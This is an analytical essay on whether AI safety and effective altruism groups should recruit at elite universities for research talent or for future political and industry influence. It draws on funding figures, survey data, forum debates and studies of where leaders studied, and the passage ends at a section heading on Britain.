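# Recruiting Students at Elite Universities for Later Influence over AI Policy and Industry

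## The case for recruiting students who may later hold power

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. It covers technical research on the systems and policy work on what governments and companies should do about them. Field-building is work to increase the number and skill of people in AI safety. Much of it happens at universities, and its funders have put special effort into a few selective ones, such as Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard and Stanford.

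Supporters give two main reasons for recruiting at elite universities. The talent rationale is that students there are unusually able and may do better research. The influence rationale is that some of them will go on to run government departments, AI companies or foundations, and an organisation that wins them over as students may affect what they do decades later.

Much of the thinking comes from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of whom count advanced AI among the gravest risks to humanity. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA student groups around the world. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which mainly gives away Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the field's donors, puts Coefficient's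 AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. The next largest donor in 2025, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. Coefficient calls field-building "capacity-building", which a member of its staff describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* as roughly increasing the amount of talent aimed at preventing global catastrophes.

### What campus groups do, and who pays

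Campus AI safety groups are student clubs that run courses. At the start of the autumn 2026 term, the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia invited students to a meeting with free dinner and took applications for introductory "fellowships" in AI safety and AI policy. Such a fellowship is normally a reading course in which a few students meet each week to discuss assigned texts. Keener students then get one-to-one conversations with the organisers, introductions to mentors, places at retreats and conferences, and career advice. EA groups work in much the same way but also cover global poverty and animal welfare.

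*Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) describes extra support for groups at ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. CEA wanted each group to take at least 50 students a year through the introductory course, send 15 to 20 members to EA conferences, and end up with eight or more "highly engaged" people who take significant steps, such as changing their career plans, because of EA ideas.

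The way organisers are paid has changed often. In the early years most were volunteers, and a group could stop running when they graduated. According to CEA, Stanford's EA group became largely inactive in 2016 and had one active member for a few years. CEA later paid organisers through one-year grants, then replaced these with the Campus Specialist programme, which offered two-year salaried jobs building groups at chosen universities. CEA closed the programme in 2022. Open Philanthropy meanwhile paid student organisers directly and funded projects that began on campus. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to a side project of some Stanford students, which became the research training programme MATS.

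In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university group programme. It had already passed the funding of EA groups to CEA, and it now handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a field-building non-profit then about a year old. It said that its view of the groups' value had not changed, but that organisers needed more active support than it could give. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) describes the replacement, which combines mentorship with funding at about the old levels. Organisers can claim expenses "from compute to speaker events to pizza", and graduate students are offered a stipend for their time (*Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*).

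The programme has grown fast. In autumn 2025 Kairos had 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, and it now supports more than 100 organisers a semester. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to fund all its programmes for two years, along with plans for a dedicated groups team and more new groups "at top universities". Most of the money still comes from the same funder, although the handover changed who administers it.

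### Three claims in one quotation

CEA's post advertising the short-lived Campus Specialist programme is still one of the clearest statements of why anyone would concentrate on these universities. CEA argued that hundreds of thousands of talented, ambitious and altruistic people cluster there at an age when they are thinking about what they care about, and that most of them will never again seriously consider so many careers.

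In support it quoted Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for EA community-building and had granted tens of millions of dollars in the area. Zabel told CEA that top universities might be "the single best overall situation for EA outreach/recruitment" in the world. Zabel knew of no other place or time of life that brought together so many "extremely gifted people (and people who will become very influential)" for years, at what seemed "the critical age for taking on new values and career plans". Zabel generally advised strong community-builders to do this work even if they could otherwise earn enough to donate more than $500,000 a year.

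There are three claims in there, about ability, future influence and openness to change, and each could be true without the others.

Ability is what matters in a recruit who will spend a career on technical research. A brilliant researcher who never holds office is a complete success by that standard.

The claim about influence appears only in brackets, but it supports a separate argument. People become influential for reasons other than talent, such as family money, well-connected college friends, or an employer that prefers to hire from the same few campuses. The influence rationale applies whatever the reason, so under this rationale a mediocre student who will become a senator is a better recruit than an excellent one who will become a schoolteacher.

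Students' openness to change supports both rationales equally, since both kinds of recruiter want people who can still change their plans. But it gives no reason to prefer one university over another, because it comes from being young, and students are young at Ohio State as well as at Harvard.

CEA's estimate of the payoff combines the three. CEA started from a rough figure by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers-advice organisation, that a person in one of the most valuable roles creates millions of dollars of value a year. It then assumed that a good Campus Specialist would help produce ten such people annually, each adding $2 million a year over a forty-year career. Even at a discount rate of 20 percent, one year's recruits would be worth about $80 million. CEA expected this figure to shrink several-fold after allowing for what those people would have done anyway. CEA used the same $2 million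 for a researcher as for a future minister, so readers can't tell from the estimate how much of the value depends on anyone gaining power.

### The survey of 217 people

CEA also relied on a survey that arguably provides the movement's best data on where its people come from. Open Philanthropy ran it between September and November 2020, inviting 242 people, most of whom worked or meant to work on biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, or the growth of the EA movement. Of those invited, 217 filled in the questionnaire, which took perhaps three hours. The main questions were about what had most increased respondents' expected positive impact on the world.

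Respondents named EA groups more often than anything else when they listed the few biggest influences on them. Open Philanthropy found that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 44 percent of the impact that respondents credited to groups when it counted every respondent equally, and 53 percent when it gave more weight to respondents whose careers it thought more valuable. CEA reported this share as "between 40-55%".

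That percentage is a share of the impact of groups, not of the whole movement. Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Zabel, estimated that groups and discussion platforms together accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the impact that respondents credited to the 34 organisations, writings and communities on the questionnaire. Multiplying the two ranges gives the four universities' groups between 4 and 11 percent of that total, probably towards the lower end, because the 10 to 20 percent also includes online platforms.

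Rose also acknowledged that the data are mostly success stories, with very little about people who came to a few meetings and then stopped coming, and that the four leading groups are older than most, so they had more time to earn credit. The credit given to a group also doesn't measure how many respondents its university produces for its size. MIT had about 4,500 undergraduates in 2019 and supplied 7 percent of respondents' first degrees, while Oxford and Cambridge had about 12,000 each and supplied 8 percent each. Open Philanthropy therefore estimated that an MIT undergraduate was about twice as likely as one at Oxford or Cambridge to end up in the survey, even though MIT's group was not among the four.

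A more basic problem for the influence rationale is that nobody measured influence. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to name people with promising careers. As a guide, it suggested naming someone if the adviser would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent that person from being magically barred from the field. Advisers then helped to assign each questionnaire respondent a numerical weight, a best guess at the altruistic value of their whole career. Open Philanthropy stressed how much guesswork went into these weights and warned that some advisers worked at organisations the questionnaire asked about.

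The survey measures value as judged by a funder and its advisers, and doesn't count offices held, budgets controlled or laws drafted. A cabinet minister who had belonged to the Oxford group and then lost interest would not have been invited, but a promising doctoral student in machine learning might well have been. The respondents seem fairly academic, since 39 percent had or were working towards a doctorate and 68 percent had studied a science or engineering subject. If anything, the results bear more on the talent rationale than on the case for recruiting students who may later hold power.

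The survey slightly supports the claim about openness. Respondents first encountered EA ideas at an average age of 20, and on average they thought 16 would have been the best age to encounter them. But members of a movement that recruits on campuses will have joined at about student age, regardless of when people are most persuadable.

### Most come from elsewhere, but fewer per campus

CEA's staff have since made the case more carefully and, in one respect, more openly. In the 2024 pilot, CEA defined a top university as one with a "high concentration" of graduates who become "influential leaders, thinkers, and philanthropists". This definition is based on graduates' later influence and does not include entrance scores or research output.

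Joris, who runs CEA's University Groups Team, speaking personally, said that most of the talented people the movement would want "are just not at these few institutions". Joris regretted that a few people have so much more scope than everyone else to change things, but thought that, since they do, the movement should take any chance to inspire them. The team had spent about 20 percent of its time on the ten pilot universities over the previous months, and at least 30 percent on support open to groups everywhere.

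The survey is consistent with Joris's concession. Even in a pool that the funder picked through its own network, only 44 percent had completed or were pursuing an undergraduate degree at one of the world's top 15 universities.

Recruiting at Harvard can make sense even if most future leaders study elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that ten universities enrol 1 percent of a country's students and later supply 20 percent of the people in high office. Four out of five office-holders then come from other places, but a student picked at random from the ten is about 25 times as likely to end up in office as a student picked from anywhere else. An organiser with limited time will therefore meet far more future office-holders at those ten universities. This argument works only if the students who turn up to a reading group are as likely to gain power as the classmates who don't.

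Groups devoted to AI safety tend to justify themselves in public by the talent they produce. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, call university groups among the field's most reliable producers of talent and complain that only 37 of the top 100 US universities have one. Their priority schools include Duke and Pennsylvania, but also Texas A&M, Howard and Penn State. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026), in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that more than 15 members of their group, which is outside CEA's ten, moved into AI safety roles in what they call an outlier year. Kairos estimates that the most promising people in its programmes now start to have an impact within five to nine months. That may be long enough to become a useful researcher or organiser, but few people come to run a government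 department that quickly.

### The argument as premises

The influence rationale concludes that funders should concentrate student recruitment on a few selective universities because of the power that some of the students will later hold. To get there it needs a good deal more than Zabel's bracket. Several of the steps also multiply: a recruit who reaches high office after losing interest in AI risk adds nothing, and neither does one who keeps the conviction but lands in a post with no room to act on it. Written out, the premises are these:

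1. Positions of influence over AI policy and the AI industry go disproportionately to graduates of a few selective universities.
2. A student who joins a campus group at one of these universities has a reasonable chance of reaching such a position.
3. The convictions that the student forms there will last until then, and the student would not have come to them anyway.
4. One person in such a position has enough discretion to change decisions that matter.
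5. Recruiting students achieves more, for the same money and effort, than persuading people who are already in office.
6. The costs of recruiting in this way, including public distrust and the sort of ambitious person it may attract, are smaller than the gains.

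## How this reason differs from recruiting for research ability

Under the talent rationale, a recruit's value lies in the work they do themselves, such as finding a flaw in a safety test or a better way to check what a model has learned. Under the influence rationale, it lies in what other people do differently once the recruit holds a position of influence, meaning a post or fortune that lets its holder affect public rules, company decisions or large sums of money. The talent rationale covers policy analysts and organisers as well as academic researchers, since their work can be useful even if they never hold a position of influence.

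### What a recruit is worth

Hardly anyone holds power at 20, so a recruiter who wants influence is buying a chance of it. The expected value of that chance is a product, less the costs:

value of an influence recruit = P × S × D × K × T × W − C

- P is the chance that the student reaches a position of influence.
- S is the chance that the student's conviction survives until then.
- D is discretion, the share of a decision that the person in the post can settle once law, superiors, voters and colleagues have had their say.
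- K is the counterfactual effect, the share of the resulting difference that would be missing if nobody had recruited the student.
- T is the chance that the person arrives in time to matter, before others have made the important decisions about AI.
- W is the value at stake in the decisions that come with the post.
- C is the cost of recruiting, including any harm it does.

The first five are fractions, so each can only shrink the result, and overestimating all five by a factor of two makes the final estimate 32 times too high. They also aren't independent, so S has to be the chance that conviction survives in the people who actually rise, and those people may be unusually good at adjusting their views to suit whoever promotes them.

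80,000 Hours has long made estimates like this. *How hard is it to become Prime Minister of the United Kingdom?* (2012) separated the chance of winning office from the power that officials have and the value of the policies they might choose. Christiano (2014), in *An estimate of the expected influence of becoming a politician*, estimated each step for a capable, motivated Oxford graduate in philosophy, politics and economics (PPE) who sets out to enter British politics. Christiano attributed half of the influence over government spending to policy, an eighth of the influence over policy to MPs and ministers, a sixth of their influence to PPE graduates, and a fiftieth of that sixth to this graduate. Multiplied by the 2013 budget of £720 billion, these fractions come to £150 million.

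Christiano then divided the result by between 2 and 20, because a politician with unusual or very specific aims finds fewer allies and has less control over the outcome. That left £7.5 million to £75 million of public spending that the graduate could expect to direct. Christiano called the model extremely crude and put the error at a factor of ten or more.

For student recruitment, the bigger problem is that the estimate starts from someone who already has the motivation and will keep it, so it leaves out S and K. It also leaves out T, which is reasonable for public spending, since there is a new budget every year, but less so for AI, where some decisions may be made only once. A funder of student groups would have to reduce Christiano's figure for each of these three factors before using it.

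The talent version is shorter:

value of a talent recruit = H × Y × A × K − C

H is the chance of getting a job doing the work, Y is the expected number of years in it, and A is the value of a year's work. K and C mean the same as before, and P, D and W no longer appear. A good researcher doesn't need voters' support or much seniority, though someone still has to use the results. T matters much less because a good recruit can start work within months.

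Dropout reduces the expected value of someone recruited for research talent far less than that of someone recruited for later influence. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the remaining recruits stop working on the cause each year. Over 25 years, a talent recruit then supplies an average of about 14.5 years of work, or 58 percent of the maximum. An influence recruit who needs 25 years to reach high office has a 28 percent chance of still being committed to the cause when they get there. If the dropout rate is 10 percent instead, the talent recruit's expected contribution falls by a little over a third, and the influence recruit's falls by about three-quarters. An organisation can therefore tolerate fairly high turnover among its researchers, but the same turnover would ruin a plan that depends on future ministers.

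### Different shortlists

A recruiter looking for future influence would choose different students from one looking for research ability, even at the same university. When 80,000 Hours repeated Christiano's calculation for Oxford and Cambridge students as a whole, it got £1 million to £10 million, less than a seventh of the figure for the PPE student. The student's course and ambition mattered more than the university. 80,000 Hours' *Party politics* likewise links success in British politics to an Oxford or Cambridge degree, especially in PPE, and to strong social skills.

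Most members of the US Congress have been lawyers, businesspeople or educators. Fewer than 10 percent of recent House members had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, according to 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics*. An AI safety group that advertises mainly to computer science students is recruiting from a field that produces few legislators.

| | Talent rationale | Influence rationale |
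|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | Students who are exceptionally good at the work, whatever their ambitions | Students likely to gain power, whatever the reason |
| Universities | Those with strong technical departments, including large public ones | Those whose graduates fill the posts in question, which vary by country and level of government |
| Subjects | Mathematics and computing | Law, politics and economics |
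| Delay before any return | Months to a few years | Often decades, though less in a young company |
| Importance of retention | Moderate, since every year of work counts | Very high, since the conviction must outlast the climb |
| What counts as success | Useful research, or failing that, people in research jobs | Better decisions by people in office |
| If the reason becomes public | Those who studied elsewhere may take offence | Recruits may feel used, and outsiders may suspect a plan to place people in government |

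The last row needs some qualification, because the influence rationale is in one way more polite than the talent rationale. The talent rationale implies something about the ability of everyone else, while a recruiter can say that graduates of certain universities get more than their share of power without saying that they deserve it. Some supporters make this distinction. A commenter on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, called the focus on elite universities "purely a judgement" on what students could do from that position to help others. But few students would mind hearing that a club wants them for their mathematics, whereas they might mind learning that it gives them free dinners because they could later hold political office.

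### Four recruits

For a brilliant mathematician with no wish to lead anything, P is close to zero, so only the talent rationale gives a recruiter a reason to seek this student out. It is less clear where to find such people. In the comments on *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools*, one person knew roughly 40 students who had attended Olympiad training camps or reached the finals of research contests, nearly all of them at top-ten universities. Another looked up the 22 winners since 2002 of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. One had earned a first degree at an elite American university, and the other 21 had earned theirs abroad. Of 32 recent winners of the Turing Award, the equivalent in computing, six had been undergraduates at a top-ten American university and three at Oxford or Cambridge.

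A persuasive law student with weak mathematics is nearly the opposite case. A group that selects for technical skill would reject this student, who has little to offer technical research, but the student's P may be higher than any other candidate's. However, 80,000 Hours points out that technical knowledge is so scarce in legislatures that a member who has it can become the resident expert. Its example is Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman with a master's degree in AI who came to chair the House's bipartisan task force on the subject. A technical degree may therefore raise D more than a law degree does, even though the law degree probably raises P more.

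A student president who wants to enter the state legislature may attend the state's flagship, its leading public university. An organiser who visits only Ivy-Plus universities (the Ivy League plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago) won't meet this student. Education Next's *The Surprising Role of Public Universities in Forging America's Leaders* reports that the leaders of state legislatures were seven times more likely to have attended a public flagship than an Ivy-Plus college. Flagships have far more students, so this doesn't mean that the average flagship student has better odds of becoming a legislative leader.

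But the recruiter also knows that this student has won an election and wants to win others, which seems a better predictor than the university they attend. The research behind Cherwell's *Oxford Union ex-Presidents have 1 in 3 chance of being an MP* used the same kind of evidence, following student presidents who later stood for Parliament. An organisation that fully believed in the influence rationale would recruit from student governments in Arkansas and Mississippi, at least if it thought state law mattered for AI. It might make an exception for California, home to many of the leading AI companies, where Education Next found that nearly half of the state's top public officials had attended an Ivy-Plus college.

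Engineers who join frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the hardest to classify, and supporters of campus groups tend not to try. *Launch a biosecurity group on your campus*, for example, praises AI safety groups for a "steady stream of people" now working at places like Anthropic, the research centre GovAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, without distinguishing between jobs at a company, a think tank and a state body.

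In a lab, people often listen to someone because of their research skill, so talent and influence do come together. They can still be told apart by what the benefit depends on. If the engineer finds a way to make models easier to monitor, it doesn't matter much whether anyone promotes them. Promotion matters a lot, as does every other factor in the influence formula, if the hope is that the engineer will one day persuade the company to delay a release. Recruiting the engineer also carries a risk that recruiting the mathematician doesn't. If a mathematician loses interest in AI safety and goes into finance, the recruiting effort is merely wasted, but an engineer who loses interest may stay at the lab and keep making the models more powerful.

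### One recruit, two careers

Some students become researchers and later power-brokers, but the usual career for a talented recruit leads away from general power. In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, worried that the movement was taking people who would otherwise have had "tremendously (conventionally) successful careers" and making them "veer off". Ngo suggested that the time might be ripe for a political campaign in some country, but everyone who would have gone into politics would have changed career.

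This can happen without anyone recommending it. Ngo's explanation was that the people who hand out money and advice mostly work at EA organisations, young members admire them and want to stay in their circle, and every organisation has an incentive to encourage applications. Yet the organisation may gain very little from any one of these hires. Ngo asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy was than the fifth-best, and whether that gap was larger than the difference the fifth-best could make by spreading the same ideas at a leading think tank outside the movement.

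The opposing worry is value drift, the gradual loss of the commitments a person started with. Ngo took it seriously and counted working with like-minded colleagues as one of the advantages of an EA job. In the formula, a job in a safety organisation raises S and lowers P. If it doubled the chance that the conviction lasts but cut the chance of high office to a tenth, the product would fall by four-fifths. With other numbers the product would rise, and nobody has measured both effects in the same group of recruits.

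Ngo's own solution was for graduates to spend their first few years, perhaps longer, building skills, credentials and contacts outside the movement. It makes little sense to tell a student to gamble on becoming a senior executive at the World Bank, but after a couple of years on that track the odds are much clearer, and anyone unlikely to make it can still move to direct work. Ngo guessed, with great uncertainty, that such people might then be more than ten times as useful as they would have been straight from university.

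This is sensible advice if there is time. 80,000 Hours notes that many people who worry about AI think work that has results in ten or more years is worth much less than work that has results soon. For them, spending years becoming conventionally successful is a serious disadvantage in T.

A recruit who joins a safety organisation should be counted mainly as research talent, with little, if any, value added for later influence. A funder who counts the full value of both a research career and a career of influence is counting the same working life twice. Policy institutes and frontier labs are partial exceptions, since a person there can do useful work and gain seniority at the same time.

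The usual measures of success make it hard to tell whether student groups are producing researchers or people who will have influence later. CEA picked its ten pilot universities with later influence in mind, but by 2027 it wants the groups' graduates to be "regularly moving into competitive high-impact roles". Khire and colleagues count placements in AI safety jobs at Georgia Tech. By either measure, a student who takes the course, becomes worried about AI and joins a law firm as a step toward the Senate would look like a failure or wouldn't appear at all.

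### Two weak reasons in place of one strong one

Effective altruists use the term "suspicious convergence" for arguments that the same policy is best for different purposes. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis imagines a man who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When he learns that his listener cares about human welfare, he says that giving to the opera is best for that too. Lewis points out that what is best for one purpose is usually not best for another, so the second claim should make us suspect that the man simply likes opera.

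The same ten universities are unlikely to be the best places to find both researchers and future political leaders, though some overlap is to be expected because selective universities admit able people and employers reward the degree. A list made only for research ability would probably include Carnegie Mellon and Caltech, which are missing from CEA's ten, and a list made only for political power might leave out MIT.

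When recruiting at elite universities is justified by both research ability and later influence, its defenders can switch reasons whenever one is challenged. A critic might say that most able students are elsewhere. *Most Ivy-smart students aren't at Ivy-tier schools* offers good evidence for this, showing that at about 50 American colleges, at least a quarter of the students have admissions-test scores as high as the median student at Harvard or Princeton. A defender can answer that ability isn't everything, since Harvard graduates end up in powerful positions. If the critic then asks how many of the group's former members hold such positions, the defender can point instead to the excellent researchers it has produced. Both answers may be true, but neither shows that the group is worth its cost on the measure the critic asked about.

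It can be reasonable to recruit for both research ability and later influence. A university that came second for each could well be the best place overall, and a group there might recruit a mathematician for the first reason and a law student for the second in the same term. The group would then count each student once, under the reason that applies. An organisation that was really pursuing both aims would also give the law student different reading and mentors, and check twenty years later what had become of that student. If dropping one of the reasons would change neither where a group recruits nor how it judges itself, that reason probably isn't affecting its decisions.

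### The argument over moving away from elite universities

EA Forum users have argued about this for years, usually without separating the two rationales. In *Should EA shift away (a bit) from elite universities?*, Lemien (2022) compared the eight Ivy League universities, which had about 63,000 undergraduates, to eight of the largest universities in the American top 50, which had about 287,000. Lemien guessed that the average Harvard student was better connected to powerful people than the average Ohio State student, but that Ohio State had more students in total who were both able enough and keen to improve the world. Lemien suggested that if support was then split 80 to 20 in favour of the Ivy League, which was a hypothetical figure, 60 to 40 might be better, starting with a trial at a few populous campuses. Lemien had spent about half an hour on the post.

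The best reply came from Marcel D, who had started a group at the University of Mississippi (roughly 20,000 undergraduates) and worked on it five to ten hours a week. Marcel put up fliers, spoke to classes totalling 150 to 200 students, recruited from the debating club and got the university to pay for pizza, but couldn't find a co-organiser or keep attendance up into a second semester. Marcel said that students at more prestigious universities came to events with little encouragement, and that some volunteered to help run them. Marcel guessed that interested students were 5 to 20 times as common there, and added that a group at a university five times the size doesn't reach five times as many people.

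Lemien's large universities have about 4.6 times as many students as the Ivy League, so on Marcel's figures the Ivy League would still have more interested students, though only just at the low end. But Marcel was comparing elite universities with middling ones like Mississippi, while Lemien's list has places like UCLA and Michigan's rivals in the Midwest, where the difference in interest is presumably smaller. The pandemic may also have skewed the comparison, since it arrived the semester after the Mississippi group began. Marcel estimated only how many students take to EA ideas, not their research ability or future power.

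In a later thread that dealt more directly with talent, *What's the justification for EA being so elitist?*, Pinsent (2023) asked why anyone would recruit from the top 1 percent when the top 10 percent is so much larger. Richard Chappell, a philosopher, answered that in many fields the world's best expert has vastly more impact than ten people who barely make the top 10 percent, and that in philosophy only the rare breakthroughs matter. Pinsent doubted that this was true of typical researchers and grantmakers.

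Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had taught a course on effective altruism four times at a large state university, thought only three to five of about 80 students would have been competitive for EA research jobs or good at public outreach. His estimate supports being choosy about people, but not necessarily about universities. Miller also thought Texas or Michigan, each with over 30,000 undergraduates, might have more really bright students than Harvard, with 7,000.

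Other forum users think the choice should depend on the purpose. They accept that a few courses at a few universities may be the right place to fill a few highly specialised jobs, but see no reason to look only there for donors or broad support, since people who could give money study everywhere and most have never heard of the movement. EA's funding history partly contradicts them. In August 2022, Minh Nguyen pointed out in the replies to Lemien that, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, about 80 percent of EA's funding came from the fortunes of Dustin Moskovitz, who went to Harvard, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to MIT. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed three months later, which also shows the risk of relying so heavily on two donors.

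Joel Tan, replying to Pinsent, objected to the influence rationale itself. Tan argued that in work such as mass outreach, doubling the number of people doubles the output, but paying twice as much for better people does not. More seriously, a movement that can't build popular support limits its own ability to win and hold political power, through which Tan thought it could achieve the most. A minister who cares about AI risk can do little about it if hardly any voters care, so recruiting on a few campuses could raise P while lowering D.

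## How many people in power come from selective universities

The first premise is that positions of influence over AI policy and the AI industry go disproportionately to graduates of a few selective universities. Testing this premise for any position means comparing the share of its holders who went to those universities with the share of all students who go there.

### National posts in the United States

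Fewer than one in 200 Americans attend an Ivy-Plus college. Yet *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) reports that these twelve colleges educated more than 10 percent of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies (the largest American firms by revenue), a quarter of senators, and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the last half-century. Other highly selective colleges, including the best public ones, educated far fewer of these leaders even though they enrol many more students. *Harvard will never be an engine of social mobility*, in the politics newsletter Slow Boring, reports that the twelve have 0.8 percent of American college students and produced 11.6 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives and 26 percent of the staff of the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

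In the published version of their paper, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) also estimate that attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average flagship public university almost triples a student's chance of working at a "prestigious" firm. However, a recruiter who only wants to find future leaders doesn't need to know whether the college helped them become leaders or admitted people who would have become leaders anyway.

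Wai, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *The Most Successful and Influential Americans Come from a Surprisingly Narrow Range*, covered many more kinds of success. They looked up where 26,198 people in 30 groups had studied and counted how many had attended any of 34 institutions, out of roughly 4,000 in the United States. They chose the 34 by students' entrance-test scores. Most qualified on their undergraduates' scores, and a few, such as Michigan and Berkeley, on those of their law or business students.

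The share who had attended one of the 34 institutions varied widely between groups. It was 11 percent for four-star generals, 26 percent for members of the House of Representatives, 42 percent for federal judges and for Fortune 500 chief executives, and 56 percent for the founders and chief executives of start-ups worth at least $1 billion. About 0.2 percent of American adults have a Harvard degree, but 2 percent of the generals, 8 percent of the House members and 12 percent of the chief executives, judges and start-up leaders had attended Harvard.

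Wai and colleagues call these upper-bound estimates because they excluded anyone for whom they found no American university. Comparing these groups with all adults also overstates the concentration, since nearly everyone in these jobs has a degree. Wai and colleagues' figures imply that about 6 percent of American graduates have a degree from one of the 34. Against that baseline, chief executives are about seven times as likely as other graduates to have attended one, House members a little over four times, and generals only twice. The House figure combines members from six years between 1963 and 2013, and the earliest members were the most likely to have attended one of these universities.

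Former students of the 34 institutions were most concentrated in groups that hold little formal power. They made up 71 percent of the members of the National Academy of Sciences, 76 percent of Nobel laureates and 81 percent of the members of the American Philosophical Society, a learned society. A recruiter looking for research ability would want people like these, so the study supports the talent rationale at least as well as the influence rationale.

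Wai and colleagues asked 1,810 members of the public to guess what share of several prominent groups had attended selective universities. The average guess was 46 percent for Nobel laureates, which was 30 points too low, and 44 percent for House members, which was 18 points too high. The guesses for generals, federal judges and chief executives were also too high. An organiser who assumes that people from a few famous colleges run the country is probably overestimating how many of them are legislators.

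### Smarick's count of state officials

Andy Smarick, a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks both studies exaggerate the importance of elite colleges because of which posts they counted. In *Publics and Place*, Smarick (2024) traced the education of 603 state leaders: every governor, attorney general and state education chief, 330 state supreme court justices, and 123 leaders of state legislatures. He found that 12 percent had a first degree from an Ivy-Plus college and 28 percent had one from a public flagship.

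Smarick used the same twelve colleges as Chetty and colleagues, so their figures fit in one table. The last column shows each share divided by 0.8 percent, the twelve colleges' share of today's students. This ratio is only a rough guide because the leaders were students decades ago.

| Post | Share with a first degree from an Ivy-Plus college | Multiple of the colleges' share of students |
|---|---|---|
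| US Supreme Court justices since 1967 | 71% | 89 |
| US senators | 25% | 31 |
| State attorneys general | 18% | 23 |
| Governors | 16% | 20 |
| State supreme court justices | 15% | 19 |
| Fortune 500 chief executives | 12% | 15 |
| State education chiefs | 6% | 8 |
| State legislative leaders | 4% | 5 |

Governors are more likely than the heads of the largest companies to have attended an Ivy-Plus college. Smarick calls an average of 12 percent "modest", while Chetty and colleagues cite almost the same percentage of chief executives as evidence that a few colleges have far more than their share. Both descriptions are fair. Smarick is asking where most leaders come from, and most did not attend an Ivy-Plus college. The premise only requires the twelve colleges to supply more leaders than their size would suggest, and they do so even in the state legislatures.

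Smarick's criticism of how the other researchers define an elite post is more serious. He points out that Chetty and colleagues count senators but not members of the House, about two-thirds of whom have a degree from a college in their own state. Wai and colleagues include people who attended the World Economic Forum at Davos or the private Bilderberg conference, but not governors or state supreme court justices.

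Smarick also argues that the reasoning about prestigious firms is circular. Chetty and colleagues define a prestigious firm as one that employs an unusually large share of Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally well, so it is no surprise that Ivy-Plus graduates are more likely to work at one. They say that their list overlaps with published rankings. Smarick looked up the top ten firms in each of law, finance and consulting in one such ranking and found that 25 of the 30 had their headquarters in New York or Boston. He suggests in Education Next that firms in Alabama, Indiana or Oklahoma would have given quite different results.

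Smarick's last complaint is that graduates of elite colleges often decide who gets the honours that researchers then count as success. Former Rhodes Scholars help choose new ones, and Harvard professors, nearly half of whom studied at Harvard, choose their colleagues. To test whether people favour those with backgrounds like their own, Smarick compared Supreme Court justices with the clerks they hire. He found that justices with Ivy-Plus degrees chose significantly more clerks with Ivy-Plus degrees. He found a similar pattern among White House Fellows, young professionals whom a commission picks to work in government for a year. Neither comparison proves favouritism, since different justices may attract different applicants.

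The charge of circularity is right about prestigious firms, and advocates of recruiting at these colleges should probably stop citing that result. But it doesn't apply to the figures for senators, chief executives or Supreme Court justices, because nobody chose those posts for having many Ivy-Plus graduates. If insiders keep appointing people from their own colleges, that even strengthens the influence rationale, because today's concentration is more likely to last until current students are old enough to benefit from it.

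Smarick's results also depend on which posts he chose to study, and he accepts that others could make this point. State politicians usually build a career in one place, so a study of state offices was likely to favour local universities. His data also include many more judges than lawmakers. Of the 75 state leaders with an Ivy-Plus first degree, 51 sit on state supreme courts. Among the governors, attorneys general and legislative leaders, who write, sign and enforce the laws, only 21 out of 223 have such a degree.

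The 75 are also spread unevenly among the twelve colleges. Harvard educated 19 of them, Yale 12, and Dartmouth and Duke 11 each. MIT, Columbia and Chicago together educated two, while seven of the state leaders went to the University of Wyoming. CEA's pilot programme for top universities included MIT, Columbia and Chicago but not Dartmouth or Duke.

### The exceptional states

In 18 states, 17 of which lean Republican, Smarick found no leader with an Ivy-Plus first degree. The share was 46 percent in California and Connecticut, 42 percent in New Jersey, 33 percent in Colorado, 31 percent in New York and 27 percent in Texas. Leading lawyers follow a similar pattern. Ivy-Plus colleges educated 41 percent of those at California's top firms, compared with 10 percent in the average state.

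These exceptions matter for AI because states have been making their own rules for it. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and lets the state's attorney general sue those that break the law. Colorado, New York and Texas have also passed AI laws. All four states are among the eight with the highest Ivy-Plus shares in Smarick's ranking, so the national average understates the share of Ivy-Plus graduates among leaders in the states that have mattered most for AI so far. Utah has also passed an AI law, but none of the leaders Smarick counted there are Ivy-Plus graduates.

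The Californian figure also needs care because it covers only six people. Four of them are supreme court justices, who may one day interpret an AI law but don't write one. Gavin Newsom, the governor who signed SB 53, went to Santa Clara University, a Catholic university in California. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, studied at Duke and Harvard Law School, but Smarick's count leaves him out because, among legislators, it includes only the leaders of each chamber. A count of the lawmakers who sit on technology committees would be more useful than either the national or the Californian average.

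### Britain

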